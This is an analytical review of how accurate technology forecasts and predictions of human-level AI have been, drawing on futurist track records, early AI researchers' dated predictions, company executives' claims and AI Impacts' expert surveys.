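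That seems about right for Asimov and Clarke, though the percentages are less certain than they look. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the author's average horizon. Counting the ambiguous cases as misses would lower Asimov's score to 35% and Clarke's to 40%. Some selection bias may also remain. Clarke and Asimov are still famous partly because readers find them farsighted, and hundreds of their less memorable contemporaries also wrote about the future.

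Famous futurists have done far worse. Wikipedia's list of futurists includes only three who made enough precise predictions to score as a percentage, and they got 3%, 7% (Kurzweil) and 10% right. Most of the others were too vague to score or wrote mainly about dates that have not arrived. Only one person graded the predictions, but he or she graded generously, giving credit even when a prediction came true for a different reason than the futurist gave. Harsh grading is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 45%. Publishers and audiences reward futurists for bold visions, which usually fail.

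### Why the verdicts differ

The main studies put different questions to their graders, as the table shows.

| Study | Sample and horizon | Graders | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years | Eight experts | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 forecasts; the result is for 11 years or more | Consultancy analysts | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
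| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 10 years or more | Consultancy analysts | Within 30% of the horizon, or within a stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements, about 20–30 years | Ten Army scientists | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 average |
| Leech | 389 resolved predictions, 30 years or more | Arb and contractors | Judged correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |

Forecasts scored highest in the study that tested whether a technology would exist by a given date, and lowest in one that tested when it would appear. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on histories of invention, similarly describes futurists as often right about what would become feasible, but too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting social consequences or which products would sell. A forecast that machines will eventually be able to do something may therefore deserve more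 trust than any date attached to it.

Hindsight affects the grading too, since graders have to interpret old wording knowing what happened. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. With the growth of the internet, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Vaccines against particular diseases had already existed for decades, so Mullins's analysts assumed they were misreading the forecast. In Mullins's study, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

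Hindsight also makes it hard to judge which predictions were easy. In 2022, Arb's scorers had to judge how surprising a remark would have seemed in 1950 or 1964. They later lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's 1964 prediction that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, and Karnofsky disagreed. Without some adjustment for difficulty, a forecaster can score well by making safe predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his resolved public bets, largely by taking the cautious side against people with extreme views. His record shows good judgment, but someone who bets this way will almost never predict a major change early.

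None of these studies counts what forecasters failed to mention. A list of 81 military technologies can score 0.76 even if it omits the technology that decides the next war. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and consider such omissions as serious as false predictions.

Philip Tetlock, who proposed the clairvoyant test for forecasting questions, avoided most of these problems by planning the grading in advance. His Expert Political Judgment project asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions, some with horizons of 10 and 25 years. When he published his book in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years. People often cite them as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy had fallen *toward*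 chance, by less than he had assumed. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range questions in 2023. But the questions are about matters such as elections, defense spending and nuclear weapons, and most of them have a natural default, that things stay as they are, which forecasts of new technology usually lack.

### Methods that did better

In Mullins's study, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios, and 16% for experts before the analysts removed outliers. The gap between trends and experts is far too large to be due to chance. Fye and colleagues had also found that quantitative methods did best.

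The threefold difference in accuracy between trend and expert forecasts may reflect their sources and subjects as well as the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND Corporation study, so their success rate may reflect that study more than experts in general. The trend forecasts came from three documents, and half of the successes were in NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Without it, the success rate for trends drops to 19 out of 52, or 37%, about the same as for models. The methods were also applied to different subjects, and extending a trend in urban population is easier than predicting when doctors will have a general vaccine.

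Among the long-range forecasts, about a third of the events predicted by experts had happened by the time of Mullins's study, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from trends. This doesn't support the suggestion by Fye and colleagues that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins also tried and failed to build a statistical model that predicts a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, horizon and origin.

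Trends can mislead even where the data are good. Berkeley Lab reported on a 2002 review of long-term US energy forecasts, many of which had overestimated the country's energy use in 2000. The reviewers blamed surprises missing from the forecasters' models. According to New Space Economy, one was the improvement in efficiency after the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

The poor record of the famous futurists suggests that habits may matter as well as methods. The least accurate futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. They also publicized their hits and seldom examined their misses. The more accurate predictors they were compared with, including the software engineer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their field in detail and criticized their own errors. This fits what Tetlock found in shorter-range forecasts.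 This comparison is weak evidence, since the accurate predictors were included only because someone remembered them as accurate. They were also mostly predicting five or ten years ahead, in the industry where they worked.

### Computing as the exception

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, and this is the most consistent finding across studies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with at most about 50% in any other field. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about sensing, cyber and command technologies an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robotics. Because these studies used different forecasts,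 graders and rules, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one study's figures.

Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. If that's right, forecasts have this advantage when a technology is on a steady trend, and the advantage would shrink if the trend ended. The explanation also applies best to things that more computing power obviously makes possible, such as a computer in every office. The 1964 RAND study predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a forecast Muehlhauser lists among those too imprecise to grade. A chess computer might satisfy it, as might a program that can only pass IQ tests. Cheaper computing made both possible, but the trend doesn't show when a machine would match people at most intellectual work.

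## Dated predictions of human-level AI by scientists and executives

AI researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and company leaders now often do too. These dates are usually based on an expert's impression of how far the field has to go, and rarely on a model. Other people can't check the steps behind such a prediction, so they have to judge it by how similar ones have turned out and whether the forecaster was in a position to know.

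### The founders' dates

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known early predictions to their original sources. The table lists the main ones, followed by two later predictions, one from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* and one from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" within 10 years | 1967 | Thirty years late |
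| I. J. Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | No date | Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good | 1962 | An explosive development in science, with machines tackling the hardest problems | 1978 | Missed |
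| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common within fifty years | 2038 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Surprised if superhuman intelligence comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005–2030 | Open |

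I. J. Good's predictions are easier to score than the others because he sometimes gave a range of dates, and even the last range ended in 2004. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date moved from 1978 to about 1994, or two years later for every year that passed.

Simon published his 1957 talk in 1958 with Allen Newell, another founder of the field. The chess prediction mattered to early researchers because some thought a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thinking. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do little besides play chess.

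People usually quote Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" from a 1965 book, without its context. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of unstructured problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. The context does show that Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment. But people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that can do every job, so the context doesn't narrow the technical claim, which had plainly failed by 1980.

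The most extreme prediction from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human general intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, other people the reporter interviewed complained of invented quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Muehlhauser found that the common story of over-optimistic AI researchers fits only the years from about 1956 to 1973, and even then perhaps only some prominent people. Most early papers gave no date, and skeptics had less reason to publish one. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away. After that the field grew cautious. Researchers who collected old predictions found only three individual ones published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist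 David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against overselling.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger set of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid researchers to search the literature back to 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive ability.

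Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. If they dated only superintelligence, or something slightly below human level, he used that date without adjusting it. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

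The predicted dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common even among experts. The predictions also clustered at 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 21 of the 62 labeled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labeled "non-expert" (39%). One explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their career.

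The bunching is real but modest. An even spread of dates over the next fifty years would have put 20% of them in a ten-year band. The bunching also doesn't show that AI has been twenty years away in every decade, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. People writing at about the same time who agreed on a date around 2030 would produce a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suggested that newer predictions might share their errors. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, which were bound to be old or short-range.

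Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, comes from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column showing whether the prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's deference to experts. An AI scientist who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

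Armstrong then grouped the predictions by profession. Of those by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. According to AI Impacts, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups had only 13 and 16 members. The groups seem to differ, but we can't conclude from this which group predicts better. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, which may explain the difference.

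### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that several colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers predicted it would happen around the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* turned this observation into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people predict that such technologies will arrive at the last moment they could still benefit from them.

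Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. If the law held, the predicted dates should have fallen close to the predictors' expected deaths, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of them. AI Impacts tested whether older people predicted shorter waits, as the law implies they should because they have less time left. The correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

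The expert/non-expert error doesn't affect either test, and together the tests are good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it. The looser suspicion that people prefer dates they might live to see is much harder to test, because a forty-year-old who predicts human-level AI in twenty years fits it whether or not they hope the technology will save them.

### What the 95 predictions can't show

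AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that had been entered as single predictions, and some statements that weren't about general AI from the data, leaving 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of those came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had commissioned the collection, and its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist group. A search that began among machine learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

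People who publicly predict a date may also not be typical of their peers. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates about a decade later. This difference could arise if people with surprising views are more eager to publicize them.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) again judged expert timelines to be poor. They used the same dataset, so this isn't independent confirmation.

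One criticism still holds despite these problems. If experts' dates differ by fifty years, many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts this but notes that the predictions could still be informative as a group. The median predicted date, under Armstrong's method, was 2030, which looks much more plausible now than it did in 2012.

### Company leaders: missed dates

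Today's best-known dates come from people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
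- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The fourth was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The one prediction that came true was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

The misses aren't equally clear. Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and a prediction that something may happen can't strictly fail. Amodei was more definite, telling the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Fortune, 2025). He later said that AI had reached 90% within Anthropic, but his original prediction was about code in general.

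Redwood Research guesses in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

### Company leaders: dates still open

According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Musk moved his date for AGI from 2025 to 2026 and then, at Davos in January, to the end of the year. That deadline is less than a month away.

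Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this partly as intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is skeptical of the date, no other AI company was known to have an official one. In an interview quoted by The VC Corner, Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching a similar level, a "country of geniuses" in a data center, within ten years. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, Anthropic's date will have been wrong, but the ten-year forecast will have come true.

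TechBullion reports that Demis Hassabis has given AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, someone who had 50% credence in his forecast would lower it only to 33% under Bayes' rule, even if the rival forecast gave AGI no chance of arriving by that date.

Altman and Musk have both said that the singularity has begun. Marcus objects in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither has defined it, so their statements can't be graded.

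### Were the executives only slightly early?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is much more favorable to company leaders than the Ledger is. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, looks back over 18 months and concludes that most forecasters expected too little progress. He finds that company leaders were the main exception and were too optimistic by "only a little". Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

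The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger records whether an event happened by its predicted date, whereas Todd considers how late it was. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics.

But "only a little" depends on how one measures lateness. An event that arrives after 18 months instead of six is one year late, which hardly matters for most purposes, but it has also taken three times as long as predicted. The rule that consultants used to grade older technology forecasts would have allowed a six-month forecast to miss by less than two months, so this one would fail badly. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long as he said. If lateness grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, AGI that an executive promises in three years might take nine, but 18 months of results can't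 show whether lateness grows this way.

Todd can score forecasting panels, and himself, against numbers such as benchmark results and company revenue, but a grader must decide what would count as AI being "smarter than any human." Todd isn't a neutral grader, since critics had accused him of uncritically accepting executives' hype in a March 2025 article, although he does mark several of his own forecasts as too slow. Most importantly, an 18-month review can settle only short-range claims, and most of the executives' dates for AGI haven't arrived yet.

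Executives also seem to have predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that the industry was right about rapid improvement but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Altman's workforce prediction was partly about such effects.

People other than executives also expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* graded a social media forecaster's prediction that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, and recorded a best score of 37.2%.

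### Financial interest

A company that says AGI is close can raise money and recruit more easily, so its leaders have a reason to predict early dates. They also have some reasons for caution, since a near date can alarm regulators and disappoint investors if it passes without AGI. Skeptics can have interests too. For example, an academic whose research competes with large language models would benefit if funders decided those models were a dead end.

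Executives may also have been optimistic about AI before they took their jobs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. An executive can therefore be sincere and still belong to a group selected for optimism. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that this kind of selection could make median predicted dates around two decades earlier, while the extra publicity given to predictions of early dates could shift them by less than a decade.

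An executive's financial interest is a good reason not to accept a predicted date on their word alone, but it isn't evidence that the date is wrong. The interest matters less when the executive gives reasons that outsiders can check.

### Does building AI help anyone to date it?

Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts tend to perform well when tasks are repetitive, feedback is quick and problems can be broken into parts. Someone predicting when human-level AI will first arrive has no earlier cases to learn from and may wait decades for feedback. Breaking the question down and testing interim predictions should help, but many predictors in their dataset did neither.

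Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Company leaders see their own unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy, so they can plausibly predict the next six months better than outsiders can. To support a prediction for a later date, they need to show that grind will be enough, which engineering experience with current systems can't establish. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about AGI depend largely on assumptions about how technology develops over long periods, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority.

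Experts have predicted AI advances both too early and too late. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early. According to Todd, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054, in December 2024, for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

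Knowledge of the field may help more with spotting obstacles than with predicting when they will be overcome. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any then available. But outsiders could also see obstacles. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods, which AI researchers barely answered. Muehlhauser judges the critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

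John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, said in 1977 that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought it would take between five and 500 years.

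## Surveys of AI researchers

Founders and executives who publish dates for human-level AI do so voluntarily, so their views may be unusual. A survey can reduce this selection bias by asking everyone in a defined group, including people who would never volunteer a prediction.

In an early poll, conducted in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The overall median depended on the mix of groups, however. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence sent 72 of the replies and had a median of 2040, while the median for the most-cited authors was 2050.

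AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks nearly the same questions each time, so its results can show how opinion has changed.

### Who answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, a survey of people who had published in the past year at six leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers emailed everyone whose address they could find. They sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people reached (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

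AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites research suggesting that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts sent reminders and paid respondents $50 each. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that strong views on AI risk would have less effect on who took part.

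A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts looked up information about the non-respondents and found that women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so their low turnout probably made the published date slightly too late. These checks are better than most surveys attempt, but they cover only traits that someone can look up. They can't detect whether some researchers ignored the email because they thought long-range forecasts were pointless.

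Who is invited can also affect the results. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It excluded responses from people it had invited by mistake and analyzed the remaining 1,580. Its researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws its invitation list from.

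A survey that misses many company researchers doesn't represent the whole field, and its dates could be later as a result. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This difference doesn't mean that the company researchers are right.

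### From three answers to a curve

Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a curve to them.

The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, with one parameter for shape and one for scale. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the three HLMI questions in 2023. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers closely, reaching 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53. It also implies a 25% chance of HLMI within about 10 years, a figure the respondent never gave.

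Some respondents' answers fit less well. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, that a curve with two parameters can always match two points but not always three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting method caused such errors by treating a gap of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 100%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, but this barely changed the combined result.

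How the curves are combined matters much more. AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year and reports the year in which that average reaches 50%. This isn't the date given by the median researcher, though people often call it the median date.

Taking the median of researchers' estimates gives a more confident forecast than averaging them, with less chance of a very early or very late arrival. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two high estimates raise the average to 32%. If they put the chance by 2080 at 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the median is 95%, but the one very low estimate reduces the average to 75%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey data for every milestone he plotted.

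The mean is a useless summary of these forecasts because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median answer for when full automation of labor would have a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI answers with those for full automation of labor, the question about occupations. For the 2023 survey, the table shows the years in which the combined curve and the two original curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%.

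| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116, rather than 2110, for the 50% date for full automation of labor.)

An analyst could therefore report 2047, 2073 or 2110 from one survey without misusing the data. Adamczewski prefers 2073 but has "very low" confidence that medians are better than averages here, and chose them partly for convenience. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. It has reasonable arguments behind it but fails on this data because so many of the fitted curves give probabilities of practically 0% or 100%, and one such answer can decide the result.

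A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski found that a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Researchers seem unaware of how widely their views differ. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

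### The dates since 2016

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | Full automation of labor, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Over 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date therefore reflects researchers' views from two years ago.

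The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from six conferences in 2023, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion, so the shift reflected a real change in researchers' views.

A year without HLMI should, by itself, move the 50% date slightly later. A shift to 13 years earlier means that either the year's progress greatly surprised researchers or their previous estimate was based on little evidence.

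The answers about specific tasks favor the second explanation. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a pop song. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date from the tasks machines still had to master, a 13-year jump would be hard to explain. They seem to have reported a general impression of the field, which had changed much more than their view of any particular task.

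### Asking for a year or a probability

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two versions of a question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Those asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities. Because the assignment was random, the wording accounts for nearly all of the difference.

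The same effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median respondent in one group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The effect also appears for more ordinary milestones, such as automating retail sales work. About 85% of the people AI Impacts asked for a year expected a 50% chance of this by 2043, but only about half of those it asked for the probability by 2043 said 50% or more.

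Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give each equal weight. That is sensible, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers. The trend toward earlier forecasts is better supported than the date, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

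The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor is even larger. In 2024, according to Portfolio, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later.

Such a gap is hard to reconcile with the definitions. HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labor covers every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation of labor or be very close to it.

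The question about full automation asks when "machines could be built" to do each occupation (AI Impacts, 2022), and the 2023 version adds "Think feasibility, not adoption". Yet readers sometimes explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, and Sarma and colleagues describe the question this way. If specialists in AGI forecasting can misread the question, respondents hurrying through a survey probably can too. Grace and colleagues list such misreading among the possible causes of the gap.

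Differences between the questions may partly explain why respondents give later dates for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents have named an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Having just thought of a job that machines can't do, they may well give a later date. The occupations they named were most often in computer and mathematical work, which now looks like a poor choice.

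The later date, for full automation, may be the better one if thinking of particular jobs makes people more realistic, but the earlier HLMI date may be better if it merely brings obstacles to mind. The surveys can't settle which is right, and leading with one date tends to hide that uncertainty. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the full automation date. When Grace (2022) announced that year's HLMI date in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she noted that it "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation.

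The surveys' dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not the singularity, and many respondents doubted that HLMI would lead to a singularity. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

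### Milestones that have arrived

Each round of the survey includes dozens of narrower milestones, some of which AI has now reached. The clearest case is solving a Millennium Prize problem, which AI did in September 2026. Researchers surveyed 21 months earlier had given a median date of about 2054, and the median in the 2023 round was about 2050, 27 years away. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

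A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, so the size of the error depends on how much probability researchers had put on the first two years. We can only estimate that from the published median. If the chance was the same every year, a median 29 or 30 years away implies about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. If the chance started low and grew, as in the gamma curve above, it was nearer 1%. Someone who had put the chance within those 21 months at 50% would have given the actual outcome at least twelve times as much probability.

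Todd, who had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and genuinely new insights, also thought such a result was unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

The 2024 answers are also hard to reconcile. Researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but to need another 12 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents probably never compared the two answers. AI Impacts asks each person about only a few of the tasks, so few would have seen both questions. The answers could still be consistent, because a machine could surpass human mathematicians and yet fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved.

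The 2023 respondents made a second large error when they predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. This is nearly the same mistake as the first, so it adds little evidence about how well researchers predict AI in general.

Predictions for other fields were more mixed. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do so about three years earlier. Their date for machine translation, 2024, was about right. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by about 2022, which was too early. In 2023 researchers still predicted that this would probably become feasible within ten years. The 2016 date for driving trucks, 2027, is still a year away.

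Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model with further training) by itself. AI agents now run training experiments of this kind, so the milestone arrived only a year or two early, which is consistent with a forecast stated as a 50% chance.

Forecasts are easier to check when AI reaches a milestone earlier than predicted. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if the laboratory chooses not to. A working system shows that the task is feasible. If nobody has built one by the predicted date, the researchers may have been too optimistic, or the laboratories may have chosen to work on something else. A list of milestones known to be feasible will therefore tend to make researchers look too cautious.

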